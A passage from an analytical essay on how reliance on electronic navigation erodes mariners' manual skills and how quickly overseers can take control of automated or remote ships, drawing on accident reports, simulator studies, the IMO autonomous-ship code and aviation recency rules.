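On a ship, the hand skills include reading a compass bearing and drawing it on a chart, while the thinking skills include choosing suitable landmarks, keeping an expected position in mind, and checking a second source when something looks odd. If officers resemble the pilots, they will still be able to draw the line after years on ECDIS but will be slower to realise that they need to. Giving an officer a chart and a compass and asking for a fix would miss much of this loss, because the officer would not have to notice that a fix was needed.

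### Are paper skills worth keeping?

The study that warned of the erosion of paper-chart skills also contains the most persuasive case for letting them decline. In it, DMAIB proposed teaching core navigation on electronic charts and moving paper charts to a separate model course. Most commercial ships now navigate electronically, but cadets often went to sea with little or no knowledge of ECDIS. Simulator time was scarce because it was expensive. The standard five-day ECDIS course dates from the transition to electronic charts, and nearly all the officers trained only on paper had probably already taken it. Colleges were also teaching two conflicting ways of navigating, one of which cadets would hardly use.

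Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency is introducing a "digital first" approach to cadet training, with new syllabuses that include digital charts and cyber security. Admiralty expects this to improve cadets' understanding of how ECDIS behaves and to help close some of the gaps that NorthStandard found, but it is too early for results.

The accident record supports the reformers as well. The *Ovit*, the *Muros* and the *Kaami* all had correct positions on their screens when they ran aground. Their officers needed to understand ECDIS better and check the route more carefully, and teaching cadets to use parallel rulers leaves less time to teach either skill.

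The argument is harder to settle when the display itself is wrong or missing. The officer then needs different abilities, depending on what has failed:

| What has gone wrong | What the officer has to do | Is a paper chart necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal lost, ECDIS still running | Take bearings or radar ranges, plot them on the screen and continue by dead reckoning | No |
| False position, no alarm | Expect a certain depth, light or radar echo, and notice when it is missing | No |
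| Reef charted in the wrong place | Judge the quality of the survey and keep a safe distance | No; a paper chart may contain the same error |
| Settings conceal a shoal | Understand the settings and look at the detailed chart | No |
| ECDIS completely dead | Switch to the backup | Only if the backup is paper |

The reformers are right that paper itself is rarely essential. But the first two rows require abilities that officers used to practise on every watch, because they could not navigate on paper without them. DMAIB acknowledges that an officer whose system malfunctions may have to apply paper-chart practices on the ECDIS screen, which an officer who never learnt those practices cannot do.

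DMAIB also argues that plotting bearings or ranges matters only where ECDIS and radar are not integrated, or where officers have experienced a discrepancy, for example because satellite signals were lost or counterfeit. For ordinary checks, radar overlay is quicker, and officers are more likely to use it. But those exceptions include some of the times when a ship most needs a backup, and an officer who loses the satellite signal near a rocky coast needs to know already how to fix a position without it.

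The choice between paper and screens is therefore less important than whether cadets ever have to work out the ship's position themselves. An instructor can switch off the satellite position on a simulated ECDIS, or shift it by a mile without telling anyone, and have the cadets work out where they are. Cadets who do this regularly on a screen may well become better at overseeing automated navigation than cadets who plot neat fixes on paper. A syllabus that replaced paper with screens on which the displayed position was always right would no longer teach this skill. Better equipment would also help. People consulted on the joint study suggested an electronic sight that takes a visual bearing and plots it directly on ECDIS, so that officers would not have to struggle with the trackball.

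### The missing study

To find out whether officers are losing these abilities, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly without the usual aids and record how much they practise between tests. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, set out a general design for such a study. Teams would take a first test and then receive an automated checking tool in random order, so that researchers could compare teams that had the tool with those still waiting for it.

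Most large ships already have ECDIS, so a shipping company would have to randomise manual practice instead. Officers on a randomly chosen half of its ships might plot one fix by hand on every coastal watch while the rest carried on as usual. All the officers would take simulator tests every six months. Some exercises would remove the satellite position and measure how quickly and accurately the officers plotted fixes. Others would show a false position without warning and record whether the officers noticed. The researchers would also need to include many correct positions, because otherwise an officer who distrusted every display would get a perfect score on the false-position exercises.

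They would also have to count the fixes that officers actually plotted rather than the fixes that company procedures required. Gan and Gan point to a precedent in American aviation. The regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, but government auditors later found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

The results would go into a simple equation, in which skill means the officer's score above that of an untrained person:

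next skill = q × present skill + gain from practice

The number q is the share of skill an officer keeps from one test to the next without practice. If an officer who doesn't practice goes from 10 points to 8, q is 0.8. If a colleague who plots regularly stays at 10, practice has restored the missing 2 points. Luck also affects scores. Someone who was lucky on the first test will probably do worse on the second without having forgotten anything, which makes q look too low. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test in half and using one half to check the other.

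The tests would have to be large. In an invented example, Gan and Gan assume a loss of 0.37 points per period on their own scale. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones measures skill on that scale with a standard error of about 0.8, so a single officer's loss would disappear in the noise. The change between two tests has a standard error of about 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13. For the average loss to be twice its standard error, the number of officers, n, would have to satisfy:

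0.37 = 2 × 1.13 ÷ √n, so n ≈ 37

Comparing officers who practise with officers who don't would require about 75 in each group. A large shipping company employs that many, but 200 simulator exercises of 15 minutes would take each officer 50 hours. Researchers could save time by testing error detection with still pictures of a chart and a radar screen, and using the simulator only for a few realistic runs.

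Nobody appears to have published such a study of merchant officers. The US Navy's skill checks and research on two automated ferries are relevant to manual ability, but neither is a substitute. Atik and Arslan (2019) at least measured what officers did instead of asking them, in *Use of Eye Tracking for Assessment of Electronic Navigation Competency*. They put eye-tracking glasses on 17 officers, ten of them masters, and gave them short tasks on a simulated ECDIS and radar. The six "experts" had taken a course on the simulator's models. The other 11 had used ECDIS and radar at sea but did not know these models.

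On the ECDIS tasks, the median "novice" looked at the chart for 57 seconds and the median expert for 27. The median "novice" also spent 8 seconds looking at a menu that was no use for any of the tasks, while the median expert spent less than half a second on it. The experiment shows how much an unfamiliar ECDIS model can slow down an experienced officer. It cannot show skill decay, because each officer did the tasks only once and nobody had to navigate by hand. But a longer study could use the same eye-tracking glasses to check whether an officer worked out the ship's position from the radar before or after looking at the satellite position.

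## Can an overseer take back control in time?

An officer could pass all of those simulator exercises and still fail on a real watch, because in a test the officer knows when to start. The chief officer of the *Ovit* took 19 minutes to realise that his ship was aground because he thought he was dealing with an engine failure. Competence is what a person can do after assessing the situation properly, while readiness depends on how much of that assessment the person has already done when something goes wrong.

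A person who isn't ready needs time, and the ship keeps moving in the meantime. To prevent an accident, the overseer needs

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the ship to respond < time available

Practice in plotting or steering by hand mainly shortens the time an officer takes to act. How long the ship then takes to respond depends largely on its size and speed. Even a very skilled officer can be slow to notice and understand a problem after an hour of thinking about something else.

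### Handovers and takeovers

In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to a person, while in a takeover, the person has to detect the problem and take control unprompted. If an external alarm had been connected, the *Royal Majesty*'s officers would have had a handover. Without one, they needed to notice the problem themselves and take over.

A takeover is harder because noticing is part of the job. Suppose an overseer deals successfully with 90% of known problems but notices only half of those that set off no alarm. The success rate for takeovers is then

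0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

Training that made this overseer perfect at the controls would raise the rate to 50%, while helping them notice 80% of the silent problems would raise it to 72%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a course in ship handling may do little for takeovers. The overseer must also overrule a system that shows no sign of trouble and has usually been right, and may lose more time checking whether it is wrong.

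Handovers are also difficult because the automation determines their timing, the overseer may be busy with another ship, and alarm fatigue may have made the alert easy to ignore. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and reports that operators' "unsafe control actions" cluster in handovers and emergencies. The term comes from hazard analysis, in which engineers go through an operation step by step and ask how each step could go wrong, so the finding reflects expected problems more than recorded accidents. It may also overrepresent handovers, since a handover is a definite step that an analyst can examine, while an operator can fail to notice something at any minute of the watch.

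### Twenty seconds or sixty

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people, some navigators and some gamers, in a simulator. Participants passively watched the automation for a while, then intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. The researchers randomly varied the conditions.

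| What varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Both had useful skills; neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom; only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or unavailable | Worse performance without it |

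Unsurprisingly, people did worse with less time. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds, less than the length of many cargo ships, and about 370 metres in 60 seconds.

The result for three vessels matters more commercially, because much of the saving from remote operation would come from having one person supervise several ships. Suppose each ship needs ten minutes of an operator's full attention once a day. While the operator is busy with one of three ships, the chance that either of the others will call is about

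2 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 1.4%

This calculation assumes that the problems are independent, but fog or a jammer can affect every ship in the area at once. It also leaves out the effort of keeping track of three situations while nothing is happening. An operator who hasn't done that will start each intervention further behind.

Decision support improved performance, which is a good reason to provide it. But an aid that uses the same sensors as the autopilot can be wrong at the same time, as the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm was. Nobody in the experiment used the aid for long enough to show whether people come to depend on it.

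The small effect of monitoring time offers only limited reassurance. The longer condition ended at about half an hour, the limit on vigilance that Bainbridge cited, so it stopped roughly when serious lapses in attention should begin. A normal watch is much longer and usually contains no emergency, whereas people in a simulator can guess that the researchers have planned one.

The fixed order also makes the experiment a poor guide to how much harder takeovers are than handovers. By the takeover, everyone had practised one intervention and had good reason to expect another.

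### Why didn't the navigators do better?

Navigators spend years at sea to earn their certificates, so it is awkward that gamers did as well. One reading is that supervising ships from a screen is a different job, for which experience at sea adds little. The experiment gives some support to this, but it was small. If half of the participants were navigators, the comparison was between 16 people and 16 others. With scores that vary by one standard deviation within each group, the standard error of the difference is

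√(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

A difference between the navigators and the gamers would have to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be twice its standard error. With an advantage that large, the average navigator would outperform about three-quarters of the gamers. A smaller but real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

The task may also have suited the gamers. In 20 or 60 seconds, a person can do little more than read the display and choose an evasive action, and gamers get plenty of practice at reading displays quickly. A merchant officer with 20 seconds left to avoid a collision has usually made a mistake earlier. Much of an officer's expertise is in recognizing, 10 or 20 minutes ahead, that two ships will meet somewhere dangerous, and slowing down before they do.

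Navigators also lacked much of what they would use on a real bridge. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues available on board and so depend more on the technology. An officer on the bridge may feel the engines slow down or the ship begin to roll differently, while a remote operator has to find the same information on a screen, which may not show it.

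A better test of expertise would start well before the danger arises and record whether participants let it develop. Until someone runs one, Veitch and colleagues' result is fair evidence that sea experience doesn't by itself make a person quick to take control of a remote ship, but much weaker evidence that the experience is unnecessary.

### The captain's walk to the bridge

A ship's master already has to take control at times without having followed the situation. When the officer of the watch is worried, they call the master, who may be asleep or doing paperwork. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself until that call. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) used these calls as a stand-in for calls from an autonomous ship.

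The researchers, at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland, surveyed 47 qualified masters online. Thirty-eight said they had been called in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers. They estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and how much time they had in particular cases.

| Kind of call | Time to reach the bridge and understand | Time available |
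|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes | Not asked |
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On average, the masters in the most stressful cases had about five minutes left to act. At 18 knots, a ship travels 0.3 miles a minute. If two such ships are heading straight at each other and will meet in 8.1 minutes, they are 4.9 miles apart when the officer calls and 3 miles apart when the master is ready. That is usually enough, although the ships may have to start turning well before they meet.

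An overseer can run out of time even when the average time available exceeds the average time needed. Some masters said they needed up to ten minutes in an emergency, which would take up all the time available on average. Designers need to know how often an overseer would run out of time, which they can't work out from the two averages alone.

The estimates also rely on memory. Few people time themselves on the way to an emergency, and stress may make a few minutes feel longer or shorter than they were. Only 37 masters answered every question. Because the invitation spread through companies, associations and word of mouth, nobody can calculate the response rate. Masters who arrived too late and lost a ship may also be less likely to answer a survey about it.

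The masters' experience was essentially uncorrelated (−0.007) with how quickly they said they could respond in general. This resembles the simulator result for navigators and gamers but may not support it, because much of the response time may be spent getting out of bed and climbing stairs, which experience does not shorten. The survey also did not measure whether experienced masters made better decisions once they reached the bridge.

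Wróbel and colleagues also asked masters what had helped. In the 37 most stressful cases, masters rated the officer's verbal handover effective in 27, partly effective in nine and ineffective in one. They rated the bridge equipment's messages and alarms effective in 18, partly effective in eight and ineffective in 11. An officer can explain what has already been tried and what seems odd, and can answer questions. A person taking over from an autonomous ship would at first have only the equipment.

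This comparison is a little unfair because most bridge alarms are meant to alert whoever is on watch, not to brief a newcomer. A master who has just heard the officer's explanation may also learn nothing more from an alarm. But on an autonomous ship, alarms would have to brief a newcomer, and there is little reason to expect existing ones to do it well.

The masters' estimates, in minutes, and the simulator's times, in seconds, are for different jobs. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies suggesting that an operator already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more to take over. Some designs would instead keep a small crew on board who could rest until an alarm called them, as duty engineers already do on ships with unattended engine rooms. A 60-second warning would be nearly useless to that crew, because they would first have to climb the stairs to the controls.

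Masters most often described collision situations as stressful, even though they must have dealt with them countless times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called the masters too late. If so, an autonomous ship should alert its overseer early, but if designers make it too cautious, people will ignore its alerts as they do other alarms.

### Does it help to see the system's reasoning?

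An overseer could understand a situation faster if the system showed what it had detected and the reason for its planned action. Researchers usually call the first transparency and the second explainability. Reviews of experiments in other fields suggest that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down, although the results depend on the task and the display.

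van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, gave 34 navigators the job of interpreting information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. The aim was to test how transparency affects awareness of the situation, mental workload and performance. It makes sense to study these together, since a fuller display could improve an officer's understanding but take too long to read.

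Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, borrowed ideas from that display and added explanations. Their system tells the supervisor why it prefers one manoeuvre to another. It gives each possible manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, for breaking the collision rules and for departing from the planned speed or course, then proposes the cheapest. With invented and simplified figures, the comparison might look like this:

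| Cost | Turn to starboard | Stay on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 1 |
| Departing from the route | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

The system finds the criterion on which the proposed manoeuvre most improves on the alternative, here collision risk, and expresses it in terms a navigator can use, such as how far apart the ships will pass. This keeps the explanation short, but the supervisor reads only an argument for the proposal, because the method leaves out every criterion on which the alternative is better. If the radar gives the wrong position for the other ship, the explanation will contain the same error and be just as clear.

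Four experienced officers tried the system. Each watched four videos of traffic, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. They generally liked the explanations. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer had paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter, where the proposed track was clear enough by itself, while another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were around. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request.

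Jose and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiasm for a new display can wear off. The study also cannot show whether the explanations improved the officers' decisions, because all four officers saw the explanations in every trial and the researchers did not score the decisions.

The officers' refusals are more informative than their ratings. All four accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. In an encounter with two approaching ships, three of the four declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules, an option the system did not have. A 20-second test would probably miss this kind of professional knowledge. The study did not establish whether their solution would have been safer.

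*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed a larger group about a similar assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents imagined being a master whose officer had called them too late. For each of two traffic situations, they looked at still images, described what they would do, and then saw the assistant's advice and reasons. The first situation was simple, and the second was crowded and ambiguous.

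The respondents trusted the assistant cautiously. They tended to disagree that it was suspicious or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that it deserved their confidence. Their trust was about the same in both situations. Few said they had changed their minds after seeing the advice, but they had little reason to, because their own answers were mostly right and the assistant was always right. This result therefore may not show that they judged independently.

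In their written comments, the respondents worried about faulty sensors, false satellite signals and officers who would stop thinking for themselves. One wrote that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". The respondents know the job, and their worries fit what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, but the survey did not test whether an assistant causes officers to lose the ability to judge traffic themselves.

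### Testing with wrong advice

Neither of the 2026 studies deliberately gave people wrong advice. Jose and colleagues assumed that the system knew exactly where the other ships were, and Jirak and colleagues showed only correct decisions. Liking an explanation or trusting a correct assistant shows very little about whether an overseer would catch the assistant's mistakes.

Like the proposed test with false positions, a simulator test of this would have to mix correct and incorrect cases, and it should score the two separately. Suppose an aid is wrong in five encounters out of 100. One officer accepts everything and so chooses the right manoeuvre 95 times. Another rejects four of the five mistakes but also wrongly rejects six pieces of good advice, and chooses correctly

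89 + 4 = 93 times

The first officer scores higher but contributed nothing as an overseer. The second may be much safer to have on board if the aid's mistakes cause collisions and needless rejections cause only detours. A researcher who reported only the total scores would draw the wrong conclusion.

The test should also vary how the advice goes wrong. An officer can easily spot the mistake when an aid proposes turning towards a visible ship. A missed small boat is harder to catch, because the aid's display and explanation will both leave it out, and the officer has to find it by looking elsewhere. Explanations might help with the first kind of mistake but make the second worse, by giving the officer a convincing reason to stop looking.

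### What the rules require

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for cargo ships that are autonomous or remotely operated. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Under the code, every such ship must have a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* states that the people supervising these ships should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the automation "without risk to the outcome of the task", and should first have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. The code does not define "ample". A minute might be enough for an operator at a console who has been following the ship, but the masters in the Gdynia survey recalled needing about three. National authorities will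 have to judge each proposal, and they could reasonably ask for times measured in trials, including the slowest.

Telling people to be always prepared will not make them so. The code's requirements for equipment and working conditions are more promising:

- Watch duties should keep operators attentive.
- The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.
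- Displays ashore and on board should clearly show which location has control.
- If an authority has approved a control centre for one ship, it may need to review its assumptions before the centre adds a second.

The last of these fits the simulator result for three vessels. The code relies on the principles of Bridge Alert Management to handle alerts, but these do not guarantee a quiet bridge.

The most useful requirement may be the fallback state. If a ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a planned condition that avoids harm until normal operation resumes. In open water, for example, it might slow down or hold its position. This gives the overseer more time to react. But it helps mainly with handovers, because the ship's systems must detect that it has reached its limits, and the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot would not have triggered a stop.

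Remote operators must have qualifications at least equal to those under the STCW Convention, the international agreement on training and certifying seafarers, plus additional training in remote operation. Keeping the seafaring requirement seems sensible for now, given how little the simulator experiment could show about expertise. The code describes the additional training only in general terms. The IMO's training subcommittee had decided in 2025 to leave the details until the technical requirements were final, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)*.

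According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the IMO will follow the general provisions in the code with guidance, developed during a period of gathering experience, and later with mandatory training standards. The committee also put off until that period a Saudi proposal to cover human-automation interaction in the code. Its working group ran out of time to plan how to collect the experience, so the committee left that to its December 2026 session. The committee aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036.

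The separate revision of the STCW Convention will not settle the matter soon either. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* lists more than 400 gaps to fill and mentions automation and cybersecurity, but not remote operators. It gives 2029 or 2030 as the expected approval date, with no date yet for adoption. The work resumes in spring 2027, according to The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review*.

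The autonomous-ship code lets national authorities count experience in a remote control centre as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. In principle, an operator could supervise ships from a desk for years and stay certified as a navigator without ever plotting a fix or steering by hand.

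## Does regular practice by hand keep the skill alive?

Navigators can stop steering by hand while still working on board. In 2021, a navigator on a Norwegian ferry told interviewers that they had not steered a crossing by hand for a year and a half, except perhaps on an occasional ambulance run. On another, more automated Norwegian ferry, the crew steered by hand at least twice a shift.

In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) gave the two ferries invented names, *Vikhammer* and *Korsvika*. They interviewed two navigators from the *Vikhammer* and three from the *Korsvika*, and watched the work on the *Korsvika*'s bridge. They had already interviewed nine designers and researchers who were developing automated ships.

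### Two ferries

The *Korsvika* is 140 metres long and carries almost 600 passengers and 200 cars on a crossing of less than 45 minutes. At the time, no other ferry in regular service could both cross and dock by itself. Once the ship is clear of the dock, the navigator presses a button and the thruster handles begin to move on their own. The system cannot avoid other vessels, so the navigator keeps a lookout and takes over when a small boat gets in the way.

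The *Korsvika*'s crew used the automation on 50 to 70% of trips. One navigator said they steered by hand "at least twice per shift so as not to forget how that works", and that after a lot of automated trips it took a couple of manual ones to get the feel back. The crew started this practice, and the owner later wrote it into the ship's procedures. A navigator returning from holiday may steer by hand for the whole shift.

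The *Vikhammer* had automatic crossing but not automatic docking, and its crew used automatic crossing on nearly every trip. The navigator who had stopped steering gave energy consumption as the reason, with an exception when an ambulance was on board, because speed then mattered more than fuel.

Veitch and colleagues concluded that the skill fades quickly, possibly within days, and that regular practice prevents this. The interviews can't establish either point, because the navigators only reported their own skill and nobody tested it. A navigator who has lost the feel of the ship may still dock it well, but with less confidence. The researchers inferred a greater loss of skill on the *Vikhammer* from the lack of practice there, but without a test they could only assume that the lack of practice had caused a greater loss.

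The comparison between the ferries is also imperfect. Since the *Vikhammer* could not dock automatically, its navigators presumably still docked by hand several times a day, and docking is harder than steering across open water. On the *Korsvika*, the crew made 30 to 50% of trips manually, so their experience doesn't show that two manual trips a shift would be enough.

The designers and navigators described taking over differently. Four of the nine designers and researchers spoke of keeping the operator "in the loop", meaning ready to step in as soon as the automation failed. They tended to treat this as a problem of information, such as what data the operator needs and how to display it. One said that "today, nobody knows" how much warning trained operators need, and wanted to measure response times so that a control centre could show, for example, that ten seconds was enough.

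The navigators called themselves a backup, and they drew on experience in deciding to take over. One steered by hand in strong winds, even though no alarm would have prompted it, because passengers might fall when the ship rolled. The automation kept to its route, while the navigator steered a little north and then a little south to take the waves at a better angle.

The designers and navigators disagreed partly because the designers were imagining control rooms on land, while the navigators were describing a ship they knew. But the disagreement still affects what gets built. A designer who thinks of a takeover mainly as an information problem will improve the screen, and may not set aside time for the operator to practise steering.

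### Recent landings or total hours?

Aviation researchers have measured how practice affects manual skill, which the ferry study examined only by asking questions. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of pilots who differed greatly in recent practice. Near the end of a simulated flight, the autopilot failed and each pilot had to fly the approach and landing by hand.

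| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains flew less accurately than the first officers, despite having more than four times the experience. The airline had scheduled nearly all of the pilots for the test instead of asking for volunteers, so the results don't reflect only the most confident pilots. But the captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator training had concentrated on decisions, whereas the first officers had been practising manual flying. Any of these differences could explain part of the result.

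Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots. They included captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets, so pilots of the same rank could be compared across fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

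This is good evidence that long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice. It is weaker evidence that extra practice would bring the long-haul pilots up to the same standard, because the researchers chose pilots at random but did not randomly assign them to routes. Long-haul pilots also differ in their aircraft and working hours.

Pilots' skill has to be tested, because they can overrate it themselves. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had also rated themselves more highly than they performed. So even if the *Vikhammer*'s navigators felt fully able to steer, that would have been weak evidence that they could.

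The aviation results probably apply better to steering a ferry than to finding a ship's position, which depends more on thinking skills. Casner and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that thinking skills need more frequent practice than hand skills, however well people first learnt them. Two manual crossings a shift may therefore keep a navigator good at steering a ship but do little for their ability to plot its position.

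### Drills with the GPS still on

Few ships seem to practise navigating without their usual equipment. DMAIB found table-top drills, in which officers can work out who calls the master and where the backup chart is, but don't have to recognise the failure or fix a position while the ship is moving.

Masters' reluctance to disconnect the GPS is understandable. On an integrated bridge, one satellite receiver may feed several devices, and officers who don't know which ones depend on it can't predict what will stop working. A real drill would teach them, but until they know, running one near a rocky coast is risky.

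The American warship USS *Essex* sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii towards San Diego on its way home from a deployment in 2021 and 2022. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, its navigators used neither GPS nor electronic charts for six days of the voyage. They measured the positions of the sun, moon, stars and planets, did the calculations by hand and plotted the results on paper.

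The GPS stayed on in another part of the ship. A separate team tracked the true position in silence, with orders to intervene if the *Essex* strayed 10 miles from its planned track. The ship was about 2 miles off track on average and 5 at worst, so the team never had to intervene.

The crew had practised for months. On the way from San Diego to Guam, and again from Japan to Hawaii, they kept their own plots using the stars and dead reckoning while the ship navigated normally. This let them compare their results with the true position without putting the ship at risk. Crews on merchant vessels could practise the same way.

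The voyage shows that a well-prepared crew can cross an ocean without satellites, but not how much skill the practice preserved, since the Navy gives no earlier scores and no results from a crew that hadn't practised. The ship also had a very committed navigator and, for the voyage, an instructor in the subject. One of the two did the calculations when junior sailors took sights. The navigator said most captains would have thought the idea too risky, so the *Essex* is a poor guide to what an ordinary warship could do.

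The hidden GPS watch is the most useful part of the method, but it works best where there is plenty of room. With the half-knot drift of the *Royal Majesty*, a ship would take 20 hours to stray 10 miles. Near the coast, the safe limit might be half a mile. If the officer then turned the wrong way at 12 knots, the person watching the GPS would have at most

0.5 ÷ 12 × 60 = 2.5 minutes

to notice and intervene. A master could still do this in a wide channel on a clear day, sitting at one electronic chart while the officer navigated by radar and bearings with the other screen covered. The cost would be an hour of the master's time.

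### The return of the sextant

The *Essex*'s navigators used celestial navigation, a skill that the US Navy had largely stopped teaching. The navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, and notes the exact time. Each measurement gives a line to plot, as a compass bearing does. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves the line by one nautical mile.

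The Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). The Navy's officer training programme at civilian universities had dropped it in 2000. The academy brought it back as three hours within a longer navigation course, with slides, homework and tests, although many students also saw it used on summer training cruises. A skipper on the academy's sailing team praised celestial navigation for being self-sufficient.

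Students can learn the theory in three hours, but they won't become competent with a sextant in that time. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes someone who thought a student could spend a whole year of classes on the subject. The Navy had already restored lessons for ships' navigators and their assistants in 2011. Ocean Navigator reported that the Navy's Surface Warfare School gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. None of these accounts covers how accurately the students could fix a position at the end of the course or a year later.

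The sextant is also most useful in mid-ocean, where merchant ships need it least. According to HeraldNet, even a skilled navigator's sextant position may be off by several miles, which is too much near a reef. A navy that expects an enemy to attack its satellites has a stronger reason to keep the skill, because it may have to cross oceans without them. For most merchant officers, an hour spent practicing radar ranges and visual bearings would probably prevent more accidents than an hour with a sextant.

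Interference with satellite signals has made this kind of practice more urgent. The British government has advised the maritime sector to practise with alternatives to GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional techniques after disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, where jamming affects up to 1,000 ships a day. Retraining will help officers who have forgotten how to plot a fix, but the skill will fade again unless they keep plotting fixes.

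### Rules that count practice

Some professions have recency rules, which require a licensed person to have performed a task recently in order to keep performing it, so practice is not left to the employer. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, contains these rules for airline pilots in *Pilot qualification* and for nuclear reactor operators in *Licenses*.

| | Airline pilots | Operators of power reactors |
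|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent work | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| Must it be manual? | The rule does not say so | Not during these shifts; a separate rule lists manual tasks |
| Does a simulator count? | Yes, if approved | Not for shifts; yes for many of the listed tasks |
| After a lapse | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, one with a simulated engine failure | 40 hours of supervised work, including a full tour of the plant |

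The American rule sets a low minimum number of landings for pilots. The long-haul captains in the 2014 experiment averaged 3.4 landings a month, or about ten in 90 days, and a quarter of them still strayed outside the licensing limits. They worked for a European airline, so the American rule did not apply to them, but their results suggest that a pilot could easily meet it and still be out of practice. Counting landings also doesn't measure how much of the approach the pilot flew by hand.

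Simulators make the rule easier to meet. Relief pilots on international routes seldom get to land the aircraft, so they routinely do their required landings in a simulator, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* A related American rule, eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires three take-offs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Pilots therefore cannot count a colleague's landing, but it is less clear whether they can count one made by the autopilot.

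The shift requirement for reactor operators resembles sea time, since a person can spend a whole shift watching equipment that runs itself. But operators must also perform a list of tasks every year or two, including controlling some systems manually and responding to a loss of cooling or electrical power. They take an operating test every year as well, so they have to demonstrate practice and ability in addition to time on shift.

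Under the STCW Convention, merchant officers renew their certificates every five years, usually by showing 12 months of sea service in that time. An officer can accumulate all of it on a ship that steers automatically and displays its own position. SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, does make some manual practice compulsory, by requiring emergency steering drills at least every three months. But that requirement applies to the ship, and the drill covers control of the rudder. Neither rule requires an individual officer to have fixed a position by hand recently.

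According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the US Coast Guard's navigation standards require its largest ships to "maintain proficiency in the art of celestial navigation", but most sextants get more attention during the annual property inventory than from watch officers. A rule that requires proficiency is easy to ignore if it doesn't specify how often to practise or how to test the result.

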